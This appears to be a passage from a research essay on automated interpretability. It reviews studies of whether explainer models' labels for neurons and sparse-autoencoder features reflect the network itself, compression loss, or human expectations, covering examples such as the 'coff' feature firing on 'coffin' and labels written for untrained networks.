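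The observer comparison doesn't always support the sceptics. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80. In another study, which used films, it was 0.57.

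The researchers then paired each new observer with one of the original participants. Observers saw all of that person's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers. The original participants still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Only 40 per cent of participants weighed all the attributes together, and the rest used shortcuts. Earlier work had assumed that everyone weighs them all, which Morris and colleagues think probably distorted estimates of people's awareness.

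These observers had far more information than those in the job-application study, who answered from one-line descriptions. For feature labels, their equivalent is closer to a second explainer given the same record of activations than to a blind guesser. Outperforming only a badly informed guesser is an easy test for an explainer.

Private information other than introspection could also have helped the original participants. Someone from Manhattan, for instance, might infer from what they know of city life that they care little about the size of a home. Morris and colleagues checked whether observers who were demographically similar to their partners did better, but similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. An explainer built from the same model as the network under study could have a similar advantage, because it would share the network's associations without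 reading its activations.

### When function and expectation agree

All these comparisons need at least one case in which the feature does something that observers don't expect. If a researcher removed the 40 passages on which "units of measurement" and "cooking recipes" lead to different predictions, both labels would be perfect on the remaining 960. Let $T$ be the set of available tests and $D_T$ the average error on them. Then

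$$J(\ell_1,x)=J(\ell_2,x)\ \text{ for every } x\in T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_T(\ell_1)=D_T(\ell_2)$$

The same holds for correlation, balanced accuracy and any other score that depends only on the label's predictions and the feature's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a behavioural criterion supports only conclusions that behaviour can distinguish.

A larger test helps only if it includes conflicting passages. If a share $q$ of all text consists of conflicting passages, the chance that $n$ random passages contain none is $(1-q)^n$. In the measurement example $q$ is 0.02, so the chance that 200 random passages contain none is less than 2 per cent. If only one passage in 10,000 were conflicting, that chance would be 98 per cent. Someone who suspects that recipes are a coincidence can test this by writing a lab report, but they have to think of the possibility first.

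Tests that move the activation marks or change the explainer's prior compare labels across different functions or expectations, and they too need a case in which function and expectation conflict. If every feature that researchers could test did exactly what observers expected, a faithful explainer and an expectation-fitted one would write the same labels. Research on people has the same difficulty. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, which proposes training in introspection, concedes that it is hard to completely rule out that an accurate report came from inference.

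This matters only if some case outside the tests conflicts with the label, because otherwise the label is true. If there is such a case, anyone who relies on "cooking recipes" will be wrong when the first lab report appears. Researchers could look inside the explainer for signs that it used the activations, but they would then have to label the explainer's own features, and the same doubt would apply to those labels.

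## Errors in the labels of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

In published tests of labels, researchers have found many passages on which a feature doesn't behave as people expect, although most of these researchers wanted to know how often labels are wrong rather than why.

### GPT-4's labels for neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the labels that OpenAI's own measure rated highly, with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such high-scoring labels, which is more than OpenAI's announcement reported but covers under one per cent of the neurons.

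In their observational test, a label stands for the set $E$ of all the words and phrases it describes. GPT-3.5 listed 20 members of $E$ for each label and wrote a sentence around each one, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron activated on it. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. If $A$ is the set of strings that activate the neuron, then

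$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision averaged 0.64, so a neuron typically stayed inactive on more than a third of the strings its label described. Recall averaged 0.50, so a label typically missed half of the strings that activated its neuron. Both figures were affected by how GPT-3.5 interpreted the labels. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and interpreting it broadly lowers precision, while interpreting it narrowly lowers recall.

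The low recall is easier to excuse than the low precision. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, but GPT-4 had written each label from just a few of the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. A label could describe those passages well and still miss many weak activations. Low precision means that the neuron often did not respond even weakly to words the label names.

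The researchers also examined by hand 100 labels that had missed something. In most cases the neuron also activated on a coherent group of inputs unrelated to the label, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. A short label for such a neuron has to leave some topics out, so these errors are consistent with compression loss.

In at least six cases, the neuron activated on the opposite of what the label described. One label was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron responded about as strongly to big and major changes. Brevity can't explain this error, because "the size of changes" would cover both in four words instead of seven. Someone who read only about minor changes would not expect the neuron to respond to major ones, so an observer would make the same error.

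That doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored its evidence. A label scores above 0.8 only if it fits the strongly activating passages in the scoring test, so those passages were probably about minor changes. Huang and colleagues chose high-scoring labels, which excluded most of the labels that contradict the strongest activations of the neurons they describe. Those excluded labels are the most likely to simulate human expectations.

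The neuron labelled "days of the week" is harder to classify. It also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tends to stay inactive on weekdays that don't follow "on". If the passages in GPT-4's prompt all contained phrases such as "on Wednesday", they included no evidence that the neuron activates on website names, but they did include the word "on". GPT-4 may have left "on" out of the label to keep it short, or it may have named the familiar category because few people would think of a neuron that depends on a preposition.

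### Swapping a neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons influence the output in the way their labels suggest. Suppose a label says that a neuron represents years. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one, and check whether the output changes from 2024 to 2001. With $M(b)$ for the output on a prompt $b$, and $a(s)$ for the neuron's activation on another prompt $s$, the label passes if

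$$M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)=M(s)$$

They used two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, places and verbs, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Because one neuron rarely matters by itself, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well a label for the concept scored and swapped a growing share of them, starting from the top. On most tasks this worked no better than swapping random neurons. Labels about numbers worked better than random choice, but much worse than ranking neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

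The activation-based ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts. Still, it shows that the layers contained neurons with the right effects, which the labels did not identify. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

This result doesn't fit either kind of label error very well. GPT-4 had information only about what activated a neuron, and a neuron can activate on every number even if the network doesn't use it to convert miles into kilometres. A reader who infers that use from the label is adding a claim the label doesn't make.

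Later researchers moved from neurons to SAE features, which should be less polysemantic. They also sampled passages from the whole range of activations and looked for inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Labels for SAE features are still often too broad.

### Why broad labels score well

Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score highly and still have low precision. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If a share $p$ of all passages mention 2001, the chance that the random ones expose the mistake is

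$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, this is half a per cent. A detection test with 100 random inactive passages would include such a mention less than 10 per cent of the time, and one false alarm among the 100 would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.005.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls the result an illusion of interpretability and illustrates it with a version of the "stop" example. Larger autoencoders make the problem worse because their features are more specific.

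*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* roughly measures how common this is. The researchers compared labels with regular expressions (patterns that specify exact strings), which they treated as the truth. About half the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.995. The other half were too broad to varying degrees. In the paper's example, a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", but a label that mentions only "Tom" would pass the usual validation.

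Adding the condition would take two more words, so brevity is at most a weak reason to omit it. But if every passage in the prompt contained "Hello Tom", the explainer had no evidence of whether the greeting mattered. It needed a passage with "Tom" but no greeting, in which the feature stayed inactive.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, check whether a feature's label wrongly covers sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They report that this reveals biases in existing methods. They also have the explainer revise its labels through a branching search and write them in a structured format with separate components, so that a label can describe a feature with several triggers. Both changes improved the labels.

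Improvements like these can have several causes. If close counterexamples alone lead an explainer to add "after 'Hello'", the old label was too broad because the explainer lacked evidence. If the explainer also needs the longer format, the old length limit was part of the cause. An explainer that keeps the old label despite having the evidence and the space is a much better candidate for expectation-fitting.

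Scoring can also produce broad labels without any influence from what people expect. McCann argues that an explainer selected for high detection scores will tend to write generic labels that are true of many features, because the scores do not reward telling those features apart.

Some scores barely depend on the label. In a fuzzing test, a judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are what the label describes. Chen found that a rule that doesn't use the label, and only checks whether the middle token is marked, did better than the language models whose scores Neuronpedia stores. On ordinary passages without this clue, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 across 49 features, but at only 0.013 when Chen gave it a label from another feature.

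The labels therefore carried information about their own features, but this doesn't rule out expectation-fitting. If one feature's passages are mostly recipes and another's are mostly contracts, an explainer could write "cooking" and "law" without looking at the activations, and each label would still fit its own feature better than it fit the other feature.

### Matching texts that leave a feature inactive

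A broad label may also be the best available description of a feature with gaps nobody can describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

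They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, they kept 2,061 that were active often enough and still activated on shortened examples. Most were highly sensitive. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth.

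To test whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, human annotators compared new texts with the originals without knowing where each had come from. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

People would not expect the exceptions for these features, but the explainer is not necessarily at fault. An explainer that had seen the same 15 texts would have had no reason to mention the exceptions. Tian and colleagues say that sensitivity measures the feature as if it had a perfect label, precise enough to produce indistinguishable examples. Errors that remain under such a label count as compression loss, at least if no reader can describe the gaps.

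Sometimes an accurate label can be put into words but is hard to find. Tian and colleagues describe a known problem called feature absorption, in which a feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates there instead. Training favors this because the sparse autoencoder has to use few features at a time. "Mathematics except algebra" would describe the first feature, but someone looking only at its activating passages would have trouble noticing that algebra was missing.

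Such gaps are more common in autoencoders with more features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages exclude rare features and those that depend on long contexts.

In early trials by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini's texts activated the feature less often when the prompt included an automatic label along with the examples. They think some labels were too general and drew the model away from the pattern in the examples. A missing detail shouldn't do harm when the examples that contain it are in the same prompt, so the labels probably added errors of their own by leading the model to write texts that the examples didn't support.

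### Coffee and coffins

The opposite problem is a feature that activates on something seemingly unrelated to its label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled. One coffee feature activated on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, as its label suggested. Another, in a later layer, was labeled "references to coffee" but activated on the token "coff", including in "coffin".

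The researchers confirmed the pattern by changing the feature's strength. Given the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the network normally continued with "coffin". When they pushed the feature strongly in the negative direction, it wrote about a casket instead, so the change suppressed the word without changing the subject.

Brevity doesn't explain the label, because "the token 'coff'" is also three words long. The explainer may never have seen a coffin, however. If one in every 50 passages containing "coff" were about coffins, the chance that a random sample of ten contained none would be

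$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$$

With 40 passages, it would still be 0.45. The marks may not have helped either. Ronge and colleagues found that all the coffee features active on "cappuccino" fired only on the token "app", so a mark on part of a word is normal even for features that seem to represent a concept.

Their other examples have different weaknesses as evidence for expectation-fitting.

| Label | What the feature did | What could explain the label |
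|---|---|---|
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Activated on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" | Passages mostly about Morocco, or a preference for a concept over a string of letters |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Activated on "exposure" in photography too | No photography in the passages; brevity is no excuse, because "the word 'exposure'" is shorter |
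| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Activated after "cup of" and "drank", even before "poison", but not on "coffee" alone | Passages in which those phrases nearly always introduced a drink |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Activated on more than 96 per cent of tokens | Strongest passages about climate change, or a theme imposed on passages without one |

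The climate label is the most seriously wrong. The feature is active on nearly every token, and "nearly every token" would describe it in three words instead of eleven. An explainer shown only the passages with the strongest activations might have had no way of knowing this. If the explainer saw passages from the whole range, almost everything in them would have been marked, and the label would look much more like an attempt to supply the topic a reader expects.

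Ronge and colleagues also tested whether the labels of five coffee features in a single layer helped to tell them apart. They chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured how strongly all five features responded to every term. With the features on a common scale, the intended feature responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one expected by chance.

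These labels contain extra detail, such as "cultural significance", that doesn't predict how the features differ. A length limit cannot cause an explainer to add unsupported detail. But many of the test terms had no surrounding text, which puts a feature that needs context such as "cup of" at a disadvantage. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the study does not estimate how many labels fail.

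### Effects on the output

A label can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still lead people to expect the wrong output. Ronge and colleagues turned up a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" while the network completed a sentence that called for an example of a bird. The network's answer changed from a hummingbird to the American robin at each of three strengths, although the label would lead a reader to expect a pigeon. Turning up a tennis feature changed the sport the network named as its favourite from baseball to soccer at one strength and to tennis at twice that strength.

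The pigeon label did not describe outputs, so the mistaken prediction was the reader's own. Ronge and colleagues cite a similar warning from Anthropic about features labelled as related to discrimination. Changing such a feature may affect discrimination in the output without predictably raising or lowering it. A label could state the direction with one word, such as "increases" or "reduces", but an explainer shown only inputs has no evidence for choosing that word.

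*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* supplies that evidence in two ways. One is to turn the feature up and collect the tokens that become more likely. The other uses the network's weights and needs no text. The last step in a language model compares the final activation with a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes the token more likely. Adding $\alpha$ units of the feature's direction $d$ to that activation changes the token's score $z_t$ by roughly

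$$\Delta z_t\approx \alpha\,(u_t\cdot d)$$

The tokens with the largest values are the ones that the feature directly promotes. For a feature in an earlier layer, the calculation ignores the effects of the layers between it and the output. Descriptions based on these tokens captured a feature's effect on the output better than descriptions based on inputs. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both the input and output tests. The method also found inputs that activated some features that had seemed never to activate.

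*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also bases its account on weights. An explainer that works from weights can't be misled by a sample of passages in which "coff" always comes from "coffee", but it can still misread the result. If a feature promoted the tokens "robin", "sparrow" and "wing", the explainer would have to choose between the labels "birds", "small birds" and "flight", and it might choose the most familiar one.

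FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates a feature's label with four measures. Clarity is high if texts written from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness is high if existing texts that fit the label activate the feature more than other texts do. Purity is high if little besides the labelled concept activates it. Faithfulness is high if turning the feature up makes the labelled concept appear in the model's output.

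The "coff" feature could score well on clarity and responsiveness because texts about coffee activate it, but its purity would be lower because texts about coffins activate it too. The label in the pigeon example would score badly on faithfulness. Faithfulness in FADE is narrower than in "lossy but faithful" because it covers only the feature's effect on the output. A low score on any of the four measures helps to locate an error but doesn't identify its cause.

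### Surprising exceptions and longer labels

*DECODE* (2026) attributes a label error to the explainer when the label omits a context that the activating passages share, such as their topic or tone, and to the autoencoder when the passages have no coherent pattern. An explainer could omit a shared context to save words or because nobody would expect it to matter, so the explainer errors fit both lossy but faithful labeling and simulation of human expectations.

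*DECODE* also notes that different explainers have different priors and often write contradictory labels for the same feature. Such contradictions would arise if labels followed each explainer's expectations, but also if explainers differed in ability.

Li and colleagues checked by hand 100 outputs of their trained explainer that a judge had scored at zero. They attributed 27 per cent of the failures to the explainer, 11 per cent to the judge and 43.5 per cent to poor reference labels, which partly or completely misdescribed the activating passages. Unrepresentative passages can't explain these labelling errors, because the labels misdescribed the passages themselves. But the sample included only cases in which the explainer and the reference label had seemed to disagree, so the 43.5 per cent figure is weak evidence about labels in general. It also doesn't distinguish labels that fit human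 expectations from labels that are wrong for other reasons.

When a label is too broad, it would help to measure both whether observers who see the passages without the activations make the same mistakes as the label and whether a longer label corrects those mistakes. In the invented results below, a label is wrong about 100 passages, and the explainer then writes a longer label from evidence that includes similar exceptions.

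| | Observers also wrong | Observers right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the short label | 60 | 40 |
| Corrected by a longer label if the cause is compression loss | 45 | 30 |
| Corrected by a longer label if the cause is expectation-fitting | 6 | 30 |

If the errors come from compression loss, the longer label corrects three quarters of them in both columns. If they come from fitting human expectations, it corrects only a tenth of the errors that observers share. The comparison is fair only if the exceptions in the two columns take about the same number of words to describe. Surprising exceptions often take more, in which case even a faithful explainer would include them only in longer labels.

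None of the studies by Huang, Tian, Ronge and their colleagues made both measurements on the same labels. Tian and colleagues came closest to making the first measurement. Annotators in their study failed to distinguish most of the inactive texts from active ones, but the study was testing features and did not ask for longer labels. Ma and colleagues' structured format is relevant to the second measurement, but a better label in a new format doesn't show whether observers would share the errors it corrected.

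Existing data could help test whether short labels leave out describable gaps in what activates a feature. Each of the 82 features with high-scoring labels and low sensitivity was tested on ten new texts, and 23 of them failed to activate on eight or more. Across all 82, there were at least 479 failures. An explainer could read half of these failures alongside the activating examples, write labels of five, ten and 20 words, and be tested on the other half. If accuracy rose with length, the gaps were describable and the short labels had left them out. If it didn't, a person could try to describe the gaps, which would help show whether the explainer or the available vocabulary was at fault.

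Researchers could run the same test on neurons using Huang and colleagues' sentences, but a longer label for a polysemantic neuron might improve just by listing more topics. The labels that researchers compared with regular expressions are a clearer case because a regular expression specifies every exception exactly, so researchers can tell whether a better label exists and how many words it needs.

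To test why the explainer, o4-mini, wrote the label "references to coffee", it would be enough to rerun it with a few funeral passages added to its prompt and the "coff" in "coffin" marked in each. If it then wrote "words containing 'coff'", the original choice of passages would be the likely cause of the error. If it still wrote "references to coffee", neither the choice of passages nor the length of the label could explain the error.

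## Whether a label reports the network, the text or the explainer's own knowledge

"Words containing 'coff'" would be a better label for that feature than "references to coffee", but it might also fit a feature in a network that had learned nothing. The letters are in the text before the network does anything to them. An activation $a$ depends both on the text $x$ and on the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts:

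$$a=f_\theta(x)$$

A label gives information about the network only to the extent that it would change if the weights were different and the text stayed the same. The rest of its content comes from the text or from what the explainer already knew.

These sources are easier to separate when the network's weights are random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes labels for features from such networks. One feature, from a copy of Pythia 6.9B that had not begun training, activates on the word "papers". The three passages that activate it most strongly are about sandpaper, proofreading and vehicle documents. The label mentions academic papers, court documents and printed materials, and links the word to writing, research and education.

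The only information from the network is that this direction picks out "papers" rather than another word. At least some of the topics came from the text, but the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, selected which ones to mention and may have added others from its own knowledge.

### Labels for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues compared five versions of several Pythia networks, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by training sparse autoencoders on each version. The first was the trained network, and the second had the weights from before training. The third and fourth replaced the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, but the fourth kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The fifth was a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

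For each autoencoder, Llama labelled 100 features and then judged the labels, mostly by fuzzing. The score was the chance that the judge would rate a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, or 0.5 for guessing. On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores were also similar for trained and random networks, so the positional clue that Chen found in fuzzing tests can't fully explain the overlap. In the smallest networks, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

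A simple model suggests why random weights do so little damage. Suppose that $z$ lists what is present in the text, with nearly all entries zero, and that the columns of a matrix $D$ give each item its direction. The activation is then $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

Because the list $z$ is unchanged, a sparse autoencoder can recover the same items from the new directions, provided that each word starts with a consistent vector. The control removes that consistency. Real layers do more than multiply, and in toy experiments small random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

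A label for a random network can therefore be faithful. If the feature had activated on "tasks", the explainer would have written about tasks, so the label isn't fitted to human expectations. It correctly describes an input pattern but does not describe learned computation, because the network learned nothing. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation, and that an autoencoder might interpret that computation correctly.

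Some labels attribute more than that to a feature. Another feature of the untrained network activates on "trainers", and its label begins by describing people who train others. The passages that activate it most strongly mention tennis coaches, but also medical training devices and a brand of running shoes. In a different random network, a feature that activates on "Stark" in Starkville and Tony Stark has a label about people or entities "having authority over something".

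An untrained network cannot have learned that coaches train people or that owners have authority, so these meanings must have come from the passages or the explainer. The word alone would have made a shorter label. Random networks are therefore useful for finding explainers that add meaning, although other passages in the prompts may have suggested some of it.

Average scores hide a real difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the spread is

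$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates only on "papers" has a spread of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The average spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. In random networks, features with a wider spread also tended to have worse labels. Only the trained network had features that activated on many tokens and still had labels that predicted their activations well.

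The paper covers one family of networks, one collection of text and one explainer, and it describes the spread as only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is. It doesn't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. The result mainly limits what we can conclude from a high average score. Comparing the labels of widely spread features would be a fairer test of whether training made a difference.

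### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. This tests whether only features that the autoencoder learned can get good labels. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions $d_i$ at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

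GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features of Gemma 2 2B for each autoencoder, and a separate copy judged the labels on 50 activating and 50 inactive passages. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for its soft-frozen counterpart (the paper's abstract gives 0.87).

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. At that limit, a direction of length 1 is

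$$d_i=0.8\,u_i+0.6\,w_i$$

where $u_i$ is the random start and $w_i$ is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, training can determine up to 36 per cent of the squared length. Training also set the encoder freely, so the inputs that activate each feature were learned.

The baseline with a random encoder is more relevant to labels that describe inputs, and it did much worse. Only about 30 per cent of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, so label scores can detect random triggers, at least on average.

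It is still surprising that so many random directions had usable labels. They probably did because the trained network gives similar passages similar activations. A random direction that is active only on the most extreme passages may therefore pick out a common theme. The label would describe a real pattern in the network's activations, even if the network never uses that direction as a unit.

An intervention test also failed to separate the soft-frozen features from learned ones. Researchers replace feature values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo" and check whether the network's outputs place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. The test learns which features to swap and can swap many at once, so success doesn't show that any single label is right.

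Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen. In the more realistic version of this test, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Someone could write accurate labels for what such an autoencoder found and still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

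### Answers available from the text

The problem is more direct for systems that describe whole activations, because an activation contains much of the text that produced it. Millicent Li and colleagues call the model that writes the description the verbalizer and the network under study the target. They tested two methods, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) and Patchscopes. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens at one layer. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single token's activation into the verbalizer's prompt.

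Earlier studies had evaluated both methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Millicent Li and colleagues added a control in which the same model read the question and the original text without the activations. A response counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the share of correct responses when Llama 3.1 8B was both target and verbalizer.

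| Question | LIT, from activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B in both roles, LIT averaged 0.61 and the text-only control 0.68.

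The averages don't show that LIT did significantly better on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on food. Its advantage on athletes might come from the activations, but its training also taught it to answer briefly, and the 20-token limit penalizes long answers. Either way, a high score on these questions doesn't require information from inside the target.

The verbalizer was not given the text, though, so it must have identified the country or athlete from the activations. To test whether recovering the text was enough, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions, and it again averaged 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by working out what the text said and answering from its own knowledge. Text reconstruction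 explains less of Patchscopes' performance. From a single token's activation, it matched Patchscopes on about half the questions and fell well short on athletes' sports and on constellations.

### Facts that only one model knows

A fairer test needs facts that the target was trained on and the verbalizer wasn't. Millicent Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned only the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them. In one version of the data, the attributes suited the names. For example, someone with a name common in one country came from that country. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and invented attributes.

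When the attributes suited the names, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. The same model given only the text was right 36 per cent of the time, which shows that the names themselves contain clues to the country. When the attributes were shuffled, LIT's accuracy fell to 3 per cent. With invented attributes, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions, although separate checks confirmed that the target had learned the facts.

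The zeros, which look like the most dramatic result, may occur because a verbalizer that has never seen the name of an invented food cannot write it, however well it reads the activations. Features for which English has no word pose a similar problem.

The shuffled data are better evidence, because the answers were ordinary countries and foods that the verbalizer could name. When the verbalizer read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes more often than the ones the target had learned. It was still giving answers that the name suggested, which is close to the definition of an expectation-fitted label.

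Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the invented people too, and LIT answered some questions correctly, averaging 24 per cent over the six attributes. This could have meant that the verbalizer had previously lacked the vocabulary to report the information in the target. To check, they kept the newly trained verbalizer and replaced the target with a Llama model that had not been trained on these people. If the verbalizer reported only information in the target, it should have failed, but LIT averaged 27 per cent.

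The comparison is rough, and guessing alone would be right at least a tenth of the time, since each question has at most ten possible answers. Still, the verbalizer did about as well whether or not the target had learned the facts. When the target hadn't learned them, whatever the verbalizer got right beyond chance came from its own training.

These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and mostly factual questions, so larger or differently trained verbalizers may behave differently. Li and colleagues still consider the approach promising and suggest testing it on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. If the verbalizer switched to the target's answer when given the activations, that would be evidence that it had used them.

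### Explainers that see only a direction

Some feature explainers never see the text. Belinda Li and colleagues trained explainers on Neuronpedia labels, giving them only each feature's direction and layer number as input. Such an explainer can't copy a topic from the passages, and if it ignored the direction, it would have no reason to label two features in the same layer differently.

The researchers mainly asked whether a model explains its own features better than another model does. The model being explained was Llama 3.1 8B. A judge compared the explainers' labels with Neuronpedia's on features the explainers had not seen in training. The researchers also had the explainers describe whole activations, which the explainers had not been trained on, and measured how well these descriptions predicted the activation pattern. Both scores are out of 100.

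| Explainer | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy of the target did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama 70B, which Li and colleagues call privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, did equally well, so the explainer doesn't have to be the same model as the target to have this advantage, which seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are. The projection is a matrix that converts the target's vectors into the larger model's format, and training it in advance on ordinary text raised Llama 70B's agreement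 by ten points. A matched explainer may simply have less translation to learn. The copy also learned faster. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 and 80 per cent of its final performance on the two scores for unseen features, compared with 35 and 24 per cent for Qwen.

Two other tasks don't use Neuronpedia's labels, because they check the explainer's answers against the target's behaviour. In one, the explainer predicts how the target's output changes when researchers replace some of its activations with those from another prompt. With training, Qwen3 8B predicted its own output exactly in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent without training. A trained Llama explainer predicted Qwen's output exactly in 54 per cent of cases.

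In the other task, a multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts how Qwen's answer would change without it. Qwen was right 83 per cent of the time and Llama 58 per cent. This gap is larger, but it is weaker evidence that access to activations helps, since the explainer can read the whole question. A copy of Qwen probably has difficulty with the same questions and responds to the same hints, so it can predict the answer by working through the question. The replacement task is better evidence because the explainer also receives the vector that the researchers inserted, although shared knowledge could help there too.

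*SAEVerbalizer* also explains features from their directions alone. Its researchers give Gemma 3 a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, add the feature's direction $v$ to the activations $h$ of several prompt tokens, and train only the later layers to write the reference label:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the vectors $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added direction. The best version used the 27-billion-parameter model and 48,000 labelled features. On new features, its labels matched the reference labels for 52 per cent of a broad sample, 56 per cent of a sample with stricter quality checks, and 80.5 per cent of a small set from the start of the dictionary. Before this training, the model's labels matched 1 to 3 per cent of the references.

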